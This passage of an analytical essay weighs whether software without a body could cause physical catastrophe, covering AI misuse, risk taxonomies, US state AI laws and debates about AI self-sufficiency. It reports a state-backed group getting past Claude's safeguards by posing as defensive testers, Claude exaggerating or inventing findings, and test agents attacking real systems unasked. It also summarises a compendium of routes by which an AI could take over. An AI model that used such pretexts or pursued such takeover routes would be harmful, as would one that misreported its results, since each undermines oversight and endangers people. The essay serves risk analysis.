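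Some people who make the reply are really talking about blame. Jill Schiefelbein, a professor at the University of South Florida, told CBS News that she wouldn't blame the technology, just as she wouldn't blame a vehicle for its driver's accident. She also wanted stricter guardrails.

### Labour for people who already know how

Whether information is public matters much less when an attacker wants the AI to do the work. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude, which it described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. By its account, the group got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm.

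*Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says that a group targeted about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. The group got into a small number of the organisations. Its purpose was espionage, and nobody has reported any physical damage.

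If an AI does 80% of the work, the same staff can run up to five operations in the time that one used to take, and at 90% up to ten. These limits assume that the percentages refer to hours of human work and that the AI's share needs no correction. But Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or made them up, so the operators had to check them. The figures come only from Anthropic, which could see the conversations but had an interest in how the story sounded.

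Such a group presumably had skilled hackers already, so AI helped experts work faster and on a larger scale. OpenAI saw something similar among the attackers it tracked. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025), OpenAI's October 2025 report found that they were adding AI to their existing tools instead of building new methods around it. A trial with novices would not detect this kind of gain, because novices have no operation to speed up.

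Labour also bears on premise 3 in a way that advice doesn't. An organiser who needs ten knowing accomplices has to find ten people who won't refuse or go to the police. If AI does 80% of the work, the organiser may need only two, so eight fewer people might back out. For now, this applies mainly to work that people do at a computer. An organiser who needs ten people to build or carry something still needs most of them.

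The AI company finally intervened in the espionage campaign, banning the accounts after it noticed the activity. It could do so only because the group used the model through the company's service instead of running a downloaded one.

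## Why threat lists include misuse, and what such a list proves

Most lists of AI threats include misuse by people, and critics of the "no hands" objection use such lists to answer it. People who raise the objection, however, are usually thinking of an AI that acts against everyone's wishes, so an attack that a person plans with a chatbot may seem irrelevant. The compilers have good reasons for including misuse, but those reasons don't make it good evidence that an AI could do the same harm alone. A long list can also prove less than it appears to.

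### What the main lists contain

An early list that later writers often cite came from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers by cause. Its four categories are "malicious use" by people who intend harm; an "AI race" in which competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems; "organizational risks," which are accidents in complicated institutions; and "rogue AIs" that people fail to control.

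The objection applies only to rogue AIs. Under the other headings, people decide to attack, compete or cut corners, and they can act physically themselves. The deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents is hard to place. Hendrycks and colleagues list it under malicious use, although the person who releases such an agent no longer directs what it does.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, divides AI risks into three groups. Malicious use includes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and on human autonomy. Malicious use fills about half of the 51 pages on these risks, and loss of control fills about eight. These page counts may reflect how much research exists on a danger more than how serious it is.

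The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compiles risks from other people's lists. By March 2026, it contained 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, according to *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers record what caused each risk, whether the cause was intentional, and when the risk arises. According to the repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, they label the cause "AI" if the risk is due to an AI system's decision or action, and "human" if it is due to a person's, with another label for other causes.

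This rule is hard to apply when harm results from a person acting on an AI's output. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice and the user follows it, both have contributed, and whoever codes the entry has to decide which contribution counts. In the 2024 first edition, the researchers attributed about 51% of 777 risks to AI and 34% to humans. The database has more than doubled since then, so the shares may have changed. They show how writers describe the dangers of AI, not how much harm comes from each cause.

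Many frameworks describe overlapping dangers, so the total of 1,725 entries is larger than the number of separate routes to harm. The total rose by about 200 in December 2025, when the team added nine frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). That increase reflects the added frameworks, not a rise in the number of dangers.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. It names four risks that companies following its safety chapter must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It sorts risks mainly by the kind of danger rather than by who intends it, although most of the weapons entry concerns help for people who want such weapons.

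California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

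The definition includes a human intermediary, because expert-level help must be given to someone. But it covers only some kinds of misuse. Using a chatbot to plan a mass killing with ordinary weapons would apparently fall outside it, however many people died.

| List | How it sorts the dangers | Where it puts harm that passes through a person |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | By cause | Malicious use if the person means harm, otherwise usually competition or organisational failure |
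| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks | Malicious use, or malfunctions if the person relied on a faulty system |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | By who or what caused the harm, intention and timing | "Human" or "AI", depending on whose decision the coder treats as the cause |
| EU code of practice | Mostly by kind of danger | Under the weapon, cyberattack or manipulation that the model made possible |
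| SB 53 | By what the model does | Included if the model gave expert-level help with one of the listed weapons |

All five include some harm that a person physically carries out. They differ over what to call it, as do other writers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes accidents as malfunctions, while *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) groups them with misuse and treats misaligned goals as the other main pathway to extinction. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, says in its textbook chapter *Misuse Risks* that it separates misuse, misalignment and systemic risks "for the sake of explanation" and expects a mixture of them in the future.

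### Reasons for listing misuse

The simplest reason to list misuse is that people could do great harm with AI, whether or not AI ever acts alone. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, a short explainer on LessWrong, compares AI to fire. People can burn down a village on purpose, and a fire can also spread by accident and burn down a city. Arson and accidents need different precautions, such as catching arsonists and building better chimneys, so the explainer treats preventing misuse and making AI safe for well-meaning users as separate tasks.

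Some people do want to kill on a large scale. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and, by their figures, seriously injuring 5,800. They say the cult wanted to bring about the end of the world. The fear is that AI could supply the skill such a group lacks. The case is also somewhat reassuring, because Aum had plenty of money and trained scientists and still fell very far short of its aim.

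Including misuse also lets the compiler of a list avoid arguing about what goals an AI would have. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes that if a recipe for a dangerous autonomous AI became widely available, one or a few genocidal people could build one and give it a destructive goal. He calls this the simplest scenario to understand, and admits that less is known about how a misaligned system might become harmful than about how people become bad actors.

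Bengio's scenario still assumes an extremely capable AI and removes only the need to explain the AI's motive. Many other misuse scenarios assume much less ability, since a person could misuse a model that is good at only one thing. Swoboda and colleagues point out that arguments about misaligned goals typically require AI that can match or greatly exceed people across a wide range of tasks.

A more practical reason is that researchers can test misuse now. They can give volunteers an AI model and measure what the volunteers manage to do, as in the laboratory trial with novices. Researchers can't run a trial in which an AI tries to take over the world, so they test parts of that scenario, including hacking and unrequested behaviour. They then have to infer from those tests what would happen in the whole scenario.

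Testing can make misuse look either more or less serious. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where experts from different countries warned that AI's growing abilities in tasks such as pathogen design are lowering the expertise people need for biological misuse. That may be true for skilled people and newer models, even though the mid-2025 trial found no clear benefit for novices. Because the claim is about people using existing systems, further trials could show whom AI helps and by how much.

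Developers can also do something about misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend better biosecurity, limits on access to the most dangerous models, and legal liability for developers. A company can limit access on its own, and can train its models to refuse dangerous requests. Even a model that follows instructions faithfully needs safeguards because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, in misuse the instruction itself is harmful.

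### The intervening person in law

The law has long dealt with harms that pass through someone else's decision. If a shop sells an ordinary kitchen knife and the buyer stabs a neighbour, the shop is not normally liable, because the buyer's crime comes between the sale and the injury. A court may hold the shop liable if the buyer had announced his plan at the till. The shop's liability depends largely on whether it could have foreseen the crime.

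New York first addressed misuse explicitly in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the 2025 version defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's use, storage or release of a model. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or criminal conduct by an AI without meaningful human intervention. Because the definition included harm that was "materially enabled", a developer couldn't escape it just by showing that a person had used the weapon.

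That version also had a clause that limited developers' responsibility for what their users did. If an intervening person inflicted harm, it counted as the result of a developer's activities only if those activities were a "substantial factor" in the harm and the person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of them.

New York has since dropped the clause. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, and lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals and replaces the whole 2025 article. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (January 2026) confirms that the "probable consequence" and "substantial factor" tests were gone. The law firm Cooley's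 *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that by the end of March the act had California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the lower threshold of more than 50 people. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both states therefore now rely on whether the model would "materially contribute" to the harm. The phrase sets no percentage, but on an ordinary reading the model must make a real difference without having to be the only cause or even the main one. The model's contribution still counts when a person builds and uses the weapon, just as a getaway driver's does when someone else robs the bank.

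According to Future of Privacy Forum, SB 53 also excludes harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute, and information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The second exclusion resembles the idea of uplift, but it depends on whether similar information is available elsewhere, rather than on how much the model raises the user's chances of success. It's unclear how far it would apply when a model helps by connecting public facts and correcting the user's mistakes.

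Dropping New York's clause makes it easier for harm done through a person to count as a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't by itself mean that a developer must pay whenever someone misuses its model. SB 53 requires large developers to write down how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow what they have written. A developer could do both and still fail to stop an attack.

Critics had feared something much harsher. *The Wrong Fix*, published by the campaign group Alliance for the Future to oppose the RAISE Act, argues that the bill would make developers answer for harms they neither caused nor could control, even after someone else had modified the model. This is a reasonable objection to automatic liability, especially for models that anyone can download, but a weaker one to making developers assess the risk of misuse before release, because they still control the model then.

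An earlier bill text from the New York State Senate also covered both misuse and autonomous behaviour. Its definition of a "safety incident" included malicious use of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained program) and behaviour that a model engaged in autonomously, without a user's request. Either counted only if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The drafters could want reports of both without deciding which danger was more realistic.

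California has also dealt with the reverse case, in which a defendant blames the machine. Under AB 316, a developer or user sued over harm from an AI could not use the defence that the AI had acted autonomously, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025). An analysis of the bill by the California Legislature notes that the state's general law on injuries allows defences such as intervening causation. A company can therefore still argue that someone else's independent act caused the injury.

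These laws allocate duties and blame. They undermine the idea that an AI played no serious part if a person was involved, but they don't show how often an AI would find a person willing to help.

### A list as a reply

The boldest version of the objection is that software without a body can never cause physical harm. One sound example, such as a driver who crashes because an app gave false directions, is enough to refute it, and ninety more would not strengthen the refutation.

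Several examples may still be useful, because an objector can dispute any one of them. They might say that the driver should have looked at the road, or that the crash would have happened anyway. *Memetic Judo #2* tries to give a reply that survives such disputes, and describes itself as a compendium of "incorporal switches and levers".

The compendium covers computer access, copying and computing power, money, influence over people, and human allies. Its entries go from basic to complex, and the last group contains more speculative ideas that depend on research and manufacturing. The compendium concedes that these would probably need laboratories with human workers, which makes them unconvincing as an early strategy.

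The assumptions are fairly modest for writing about AI takeover. The imagined AI matches human experts in most skills that don't require physical work, and it processes information and copies itself much faster than people can. The author avoids assuming that it is superintelligent or rapidly improving itself, because a sceptic could reject the whole list by rejecting either assumption.

However, the compendium also assumes that the AI has a goal concerning the physical world that most people would resist. That assumption is reasonable in a reply to someone who says that even a hostile AI would be harmless, but it means the compendium can't also be evidence that an AI would be hostile. Expert ability in law, medicine, hacking and psychology all at once is also a lot to assume, even if each ability is only at a human level.

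The author answers two objections that matter for any such list. If someone rejects a particular entry, the author replies that the AI needs only some of its options to be realistic. If someone points out that people have done most of these things for years without causing extinction, the author replies that few people have extreme goals and few would accept human extinction. The author adds that one AI could combine more skills than any person has, while a human team with the same skills would struggle to stay coordinated.

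The points about rare goals depend on the assumption that the AI has such a goal. The point about coordination is stronger, because copies of one model need no recruitment and can share work quickly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face formed a very large team by human standards, though many other agents in the same test did not join the attack.

The author also argues that a very intelligent AI would think of options nobody has listed. That may be true, but an option nobody can describe can't refute an objector who asks for an example. The argument is better used as a reason for caution after a critic has shown that some routes to physical harm exist.

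### Five routes at 10% each

Suppose a critic describes five routes by which an AI could do serious physical harm, and a sceptic thinks each has only a 10% chance of working. If the routes are independent, there is a 59% chance (0.9^5) that none would work and a 41% chance that at least one would. With ten routes, the chance that at least one would work rises to 65%. A sceptic can therefore doubt every route on a list and still have good reason to worry that at least one would work.

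But the routes may all depend on the same thing. For example, each might require the AI to operate unnoticed for a month, and people might notice it 90% of the time. If every route works when the AI stays hidden and none works otherwise, each route has a 10% chance of working, and the chance that at least one of the five works is also 10%.

Intermediate cases are also possible. In every row of this table, each of the five routes has a 10% chance of being open overall. Once the shared condition holds, the routes are independent.

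| Chance that the shared condition holds | Chance that each route is open if it does | Chance that at least one route is open |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 41% |
| 50% | 20% | 34% |
| 20% | 50% | 19% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

If every route depends on the same condition, adding routes can't raise the total probability above the chance that the condition holds. If that chance is 20%, even a thousand routes give a total of at most 20%. A critic would do better to find one route that doesn't need the condition.

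Real safeguards sometimes work this way. AISI's staff shut down every run, so they did not need a separate defence against each thing their agent might have tried next. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly advise looking for both alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities before judging overall risk. A shared vulnerability can help an attacker too, since one weakness in a widely used program may open many routes at once.

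The routes can also be incompatible. Hendrycks and colleagues say that some of the catastrophes they outline could not happen together. Five incompatible routes at 10% each would give a 50% chance that one of them happens, compared with 41% if they were independent. Nobody can calculate the total from the separate probabilities without knowing how the routes are related.

Some entries may also be steps toward harm instead of separate routes to it. Money in an AI's account hurts nobody until the AI spends it on something harmful. A plan that needs five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, has only about a 33% chance of working. Each added step makes a plan less likely to succeed, while each alternative route makes success more likely, so counting the entries on a list that mixes them doesn't show how likely harm is.

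*Memetic Judo #2* says that its later strategies depend more on one another and on resources than its earlier ones do, and that many of the techniques reinforce each other. This weakens the reply to a sceptic who rejects one entry. The list loses little if the other entries can work without it, but if the AI can't get any money, for example, several later entries may fail too.

Software has already caused harm through advice and damage through machinery, so the claim that it has no route to physical harm is false. The arithmetic matters only for the more careful claim that any route to a catastrophe is very unlikely to be open. To support that claim, a critic needs to explain how the routes are related and how much harm each could do.

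### From misuse to takeover

In *Superintelligence FAQ*, an imagined sceptic distinguishes misuse from a hostile AI. The sceptic accepts that an AI could help an enemy government invent superweapons, "but then the problem is the enemy government, not the AI per se", and asks for a reason to fear the AI itself. Alexander answers with separate arguments about what a hostile superintelligence could do, so he does not treat the government's weapons as such a reason.

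The sceptic is right that this example is not evidence of a hostile AI. But calling the government "the problem" doesn't help much in deciding what to prevent. If the government could not have invented the weapon without the AI, denying it access to the AI would prevent the disaster as surely as changing its intentions would, so people within range of the weapon have reason to care about both.

Swoboda and colleagues examine a broader argument for turning attention back to people, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. By frailty they mean ordinary human limits, such as poor foresight, overconfidence and malice. According to this argument, AI can threaten human existence only where people are frail in these ways, so reducing the frailty would reduce the threat. Since we have other reasons to reduce it, on this view there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent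 AI takes over.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that many serious risks depend on human frailty, but doubt that all of them do. Researchers working separately might each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous when others combine their results. A defender could reply that combining the results without enough care is also frailty. But if we attribute every bad outcome to frailty, the argument becomes trivial, because it means only that people could have prevented the disaster by behaving differently at some point.

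Swoboda and colleagues find the conclusion even weaker. Even if human frailty is behind every risk, people may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. A society also may not have to choose between working on carelessness and superintelligence. They doubt that people can overcome their limits well enough, and note that leading experts disagree so much about AI risk that at least some of them must be badly wrong.

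This last point supports humility more than any particular worry, because the experts who are badly wrong could be the pessimists. But their main criticism is sound. Even if people are involved in every AI disaster, it doesn't follow that they would notice the danger or be able to stop it.

Swoboda and colleagues are less persuasive about a related argument, that people would have several chances to stop a superintelligence, such as keeping control of the resources it needs, refusing it access to weapons, or shutting it down. They reply that this underestimates a superintelligence, which by definition far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual task, including persuasion. They conclude that it would probably find ways to get resources without human help. But defining the imagined AI as clever doesn't guarantee that banks, suppliers and power companies will do what it needs. Showing that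 they would requires evidence about the channels it would act through.

Critics often look to misuse for that evidence because, they argue, the same channels work whether a person or an AI supplies the intent. An industrial controller that accepts a command from an intruder will accept the same command from a misaligned AI, and a courier who asks no questions will deliver a parcel for either. Bengio writes that a person might give an AI a destructive goal, or an AI might adopt a harmful subgoal while pursuing a harmless goal that people gave it. He adds that an AI with "no actual robotic body" could do great damage by manipulating people.

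The argument is right about the channel, but a human attacker usually supplies much more than intent. He may have money, a legal identity, somewhere to work and a pair of hands, and he can notice when the AI has invented something and ask again. An AI acting alone would have to find substitutes for all of these, while its developer might be trying to stop it. The inference from misuse to an AI acting alone therefore holds only if the AI would pursue the harmful aim, could replace what the person contributed, and could get past any extra barriers it faced without that person.

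Misuse is the best evidence of what an AI could do with its own aim when the human contributed little except the aim. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted, Claude reportedly did most of the work, so the case is fairly good evidence of what a similar model could do in a network if it had such an aim itself. But people still chose the targets, arranged the access to Claude and had to check its findings. AISI's tests also provide some evidence about aims, because agents took harmful steps against real people without being asked to. But those agents were trying to complete an assigned hacking challenge, which is very different from wanting to overpower humanity.

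The inference is very weak for the Las Vegas attack, because without the soldier, the chatbot would only have produced answers on a screen. The case shows that AI can contribute to physical harm through a willing person, but it provides almost no evidence about whether an AI could find such a person when it needed one.

Failed misuse is also limited evidence that an AI acting alone would fail. Most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial could not complete the laboratory work even with a model's help. If they failed because they lacked manual skill, an AI that hired a skilled technician might do better than one that advised a beginner, though it would have to get the technician to cooperate.

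Safeguards differ in whether they address misuse, misalignment or both. A relief valve protects a plant from both a saboteur and a misaligned AI because it responds to high pressure regardless of why the pressure rose. Closing a suspicious user's account may stop misuse, but it doesn't stop a model from misbehaving for an innocent user. Training a model to have better aims could help with both problems if the model refuses harmful instructions and has no harmful plans of its own.

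Overpowering humanity would also require much more than one successful attack. A terrorist may achieve his aim with a single attack, even if the police arrest him the same day, but an AI trying to take control would have to keep succeeding after people noticed it, while they changed passwords, cut connections and stopped doing what it asked.

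## What the lack of hands does limit

An AI that had to keep succeeding after people noticed it would need time, materials and a reliable supply of electricity. Premises 4 and 5 are about those needs. Premise 4, that whatever gets past people is too small to be catastrophic, is most convincing as a claim about speed. Building something powerful takes much longer than thinking of it, which gives people time to respond. Premise 5 is that an AI would not turn on the people who keep its hardware running. An objector can accept both premises and still agree that software can open valves and hire couriers.

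### Experiments take time

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of WIRED, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he argues that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading the existing research and thinking about it. The research is incomplete and often contradictory, so someone has to do more experiments. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly also writes on his blog, The Technium, that experiments on living things take days, months or years to give a result.

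Kelly was arguing against the hope that AI would quickly cure cancer or ageing. He accepts that AI could speed up science, partly through simulation. But a simulation runs faster than what it imitates only because it leaves something out, and people have to compare it with reality to find out whether the omission matters. The same limit applies to an AI trying to invent a weapon, although an attacker can skip the years of testing needed to show that a medicine is safe.

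Suppose a project needs 20 rounds of work, each with two months of thinking and a one-month experiment whose result determines what to try next. The whole project takes five years. If an AI did the thinking 10,000 times faster, those 40 months would shrink to about three hours, but the experiments would still take 20 months, so the project would be only three times as fast. Running experiments at the same time would help only with those that didn't depend on each other's results.

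Better judgement could save more time than faster thinking, because it could reduce the number of rounds of experiments needed. How wrong thinkism is therefore depends on how many experiments a very capable mind could skip.

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated this with a reader in the comments on one of his essays. Lee agreed that a million AIs, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could design a rocket much sooner than a human team could, but he said someone would still have to build and test it. The reader replied that physical tests are only a shortcut for people who don't have enough computing power to simulate everything, and that engineers don't design skyscrapers by building one after another until one stays standing. Lee answered that nobody will ever simulate a launch atom by atom, so every simulation contains simplifications that only a real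 test can check. He added that a supplier might send a part that doesn't match its description.

Engineers can get a new skyscraper right the first time because other people have spent more than a century testing steel and concrete and investigating collapsed buildings. The example therefore supports the reader when the materials are familiar, but Lee when they aren't. The reader's stronger point is that a hostile AI could still run tests, and would only have to finish the necessary ones before people could react.

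### Intelligence and resources

Even a perfect design needs materials, machines and workers. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Lee argues that chess misleads people about how much skill alone can achieve, because both players start with the same pieces and a small difference in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would start far behind governments and large companies, which already control essential resources and don't want to give them up.

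Lee's historical example is the Second World War. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped the United States build nuclear weapons, and Alan Turing helped Britain read German messages. Their governments supplied the enormous resources that made their ideas useful, and less brilliant political leaders had no trouble staying in charge. This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, but we can't infer much from it about whether the scientists could have taken power, because they weren't trying to.

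Lee also expects people to have AI on their side. If rival companies are only a few months behind the leader, the best AI would face people advised by the second-best. That would protect people considerably if the advisers were reliable. But companies train their models in similar ways, so whatever made the best one turn against people might also have affected the others.

*AI as Normal Technology*, co-written by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, gives a different reason to expect delay. It separates the invention of a method from the products that people build with it, their early adoption, and the slower process in which people adapt to them. Large language models are an invention, for example, while a code editor that uses one is a product. There can be a long wait between the stages. Factories had electric motors for decades before they got most of the benefit, because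 owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work.

In their 2025 essay behind these slides, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They think a very capable system could still control very little, because people decide what to connect it to. They are more hopeful about keeping power from AI than about getting its aims right. Many people who fear superintelligence assume instead that a capable enough system will gain power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving it good aims.

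A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that gradual effects don't make AI a normal technology, because they may be gradual only at first. The argument from slow adoption also covers only people who choose to use a product, and an intruder can harm people who never made that choice. Hugging Face, for example, never adopted the OpenAI agents that broke into it. Slow adoption does limit what an intruder can reach, since a factory that runs on handwheels and paper has little to hack, but it can't protect machinery that people connected to networks years ago.

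### A few helpers with a laboratory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligence might avoid most of these delays. The online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) suggests that such an AI might not need robots at all, and that "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab" could be enough.

The claim rests on the idea that living things are already tiny machines that copy themselves. They describe a tree as a self-replicating factory that turns air into wood. If an AI could design such a factory for its own purposes, it would not need to build an industry, because its first product would do the building. They think the hard part is understanding the design language of DNA, not making the tools. Their "best wild guess", quoted in Understanding AI, is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand that language well enough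 to design new forms of life.

Trees prove that such machinery can exist, but not that anyone could design a new kind on paper and have it work, since evolution produced trees through an immense number of trials. In another supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would have to spend some time on physical tests, but say that this probably wouldn't be much of a hindrance. Their claim assumes that existing data already contain most of what the AI would need to know, and that its predictions would be good enough that it would need only a few tests.

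Lee finds this hard to reconcile with the book's argument about training. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow AI systems instead of crafting them, so they can't predict how the systems will turn out. They compare this with evolution, where nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail. Lee asks why living things should become predictable when the designer is an AI. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because an AI might design an organism for one job without being able to predict how it would evolve, just as an engineer can design a boat that floats without being able to predict every wave. But the comparison with evolution does weaken confidence that a week of thought would be enough.

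*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, makes a more technical criticism. Its author accepts that an AI could be much more intelligent than people and learn from far less data, but says it would still need some data. A new kind of nanobot, a machine built on the scale of molecules, would have parts whose behaviour nobody has measured. Some of the experiments would therefore have to test how the physical world works, and clever design couldn't replace them. The author is "pretty certain" that people don't yet know enough about such machines to design one.

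This is a good objection to machines unlike anything in nature, which is how the author defines the problem. It is less decisive against designs close to known biology, where researchers already have a lot of data. Nobody has shown where the boundary lies, so both sides are partly guessing.

The number of experiments also affects secrecy. Here is the same imaginary project with a 5% chance each month that someone notices and stops it.

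| | Rounds | Time needed | Chance that nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 20 | 60 months | 5% |
| Thinking 10,000 times faster | 20 | 20 months | 36% |
| Faster thinking and better predictions | 5 | 5 months | 77% |
| Faster thinking and almost perfect predictions | 1 | 1 month | 95% |

If an AI could predict almost everything, two assistants might finish before anyone asked what they were doing. If it needed 20 rounds, they would have to work, order supplies and keep the project secret for nearly two years. They would also need practical skill. Most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed at laboratory work even with AI advice, so the AI would probably have to recruit trained people, who are more likely to recognise a dangerous project.

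### An AI that needs people

Premise 5 would still apply to an AI that had solved all these problems. If it wanted to keep running and understood how much it depended on people for electricity, chips and repairs, it would have a reason to keep people alive.

Some people who worry a great deal about AI accept this reasoning. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposes a test of when it would stop applying. She calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human dropped dead. The definition includes the chips, power plants, mines and robots that the AIs would need. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that AIs would have to become self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would destroy themselves too.

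The argument is therefore strongest against the claim that an AI that plans ahead would deliberately cause human extinction. But even an AI that needs some people does not necessarily need all eight billion. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. Fifty million would be about 0.6% of humanity. The real number would be larger, because those people would also need farmers, doctors, and teachers for their children.

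Dependence on human workers gives no such protection against an AI that takes power and keeps people working. It may make that outcome more likely, because an AI that needs labour has a reason to control the workers. Slave owners kept control of the people they enslaved while depending on their labour. Workers can sometimes use this dependence to bargain, for example by striking at a power station, but only if enough of them act together. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world, and stay in control, while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

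A system might not care about its own survival. An agent whose only aim is to finish a task by Friday, for example, has no reason to care whether the power stays on at the weekend. Premise 5 still has some force for such systems, because most very large projects take a long time and a system has to stay running to complete them. A system with no interest in next week is more likely to cause an accident than to carry out a long plan to kill everyone. A system could also want to survive but misjudge what survival requires. Mythos 5 produced overoptimistic plans when Anthropic tested it on chemistry, and a more powerful AI that was equally overoptimistic about its robots might dispense with people too early.

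The argument mostly doesn't apply to misuse. Almost all attackers depend on civilisation too, and few would want to end it, but a person can kill thousands of people without disabling a single data centre.

### How long people would be needed

Forecasts of when AI will become self-sufficient differ widely. In January 2026 Cotra thought it might happen within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra and Lee debated their reasons with the editor Clara Collier in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

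Cotra thinks the main problem with today's humanoid robots is their software. If so, better AI would make existing bodies more useful, and companies are already producing thousands or tens of thousands of them. She expects companies to automate chip factories and power stations while AI becomes more intelligent. Once AI was capable enough, she thinks, regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks would delay its spread through the AI industry by only a couple of years. She also thinks humanoid robots might not be needed, because superintelligent systems could direct laboratory work and invent tiny machines that copy themselves. That possibility depends on the same assumptions about experiments as the few-helpers claim.

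Lee thinks robot bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades and heal its own small injuries, while a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs within days. Lee doesn't think a working prototype with all the important human abilities exists. Once one does, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

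Lee bases this partly on a prediction he got wrong. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots were delivering lunch, and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. They worked well and, as far as he could tell, needed no major breakthrough. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, and suggests repairs, human labour and thin profits as possible reasons. The example is evidence that a machine can work well for years without spreading quickly, but it is weaker evidence about how quickly robots that could do almost any job would spread, because the profits from those would be far larger.

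During the debate, Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if production of good robots doubled every year, as people do with trends in solar panels and batteries. The table shows the year in which enough useful robots would be working if companies made 10,000 in the first year and doubled production every year after that.

| Working robots needed | If robots never wear out | If each robot lasts a week |
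|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Year 7 | Year 14 |
| 10 million | Year 10 | Year 17 |
| 100 million | Year 14 | Year 20 |
| 1 billion | Year 17 | Year 24 |

Cotra says that sustaining an AI civilisation of reasonable size would take "millions of bodies". That fits her ten-year forecast if the doubling starts now and the robots last. Reaching Lee's figure of 100 million to a billion would take 14 to 17 years even with perfect robots. How often robots need repair or replacement matters about as much as how many are needed. If each robot lasted a week, keeping a billion working would require factories to make an absurd 52 billion a year, and robots that broke down so often would never be good enough to start the doubling.

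The doubling itself is doubtful. Lee agrees that growth becomes fairly predictable once a product is ready for mass production, but says nobody can predict when a robot will become reliable enough. Ten years ago, self-driving software handled about 99% of situations correctly, and forecasting when it would reach 99.99% proved very hard. Growth from a small base also tends to slow as factories run short of parts, workers or customers. But AI that was good at engineering might shorten the doubling time. If production doubled every six months, the total would pass 100 million in less than eight years.

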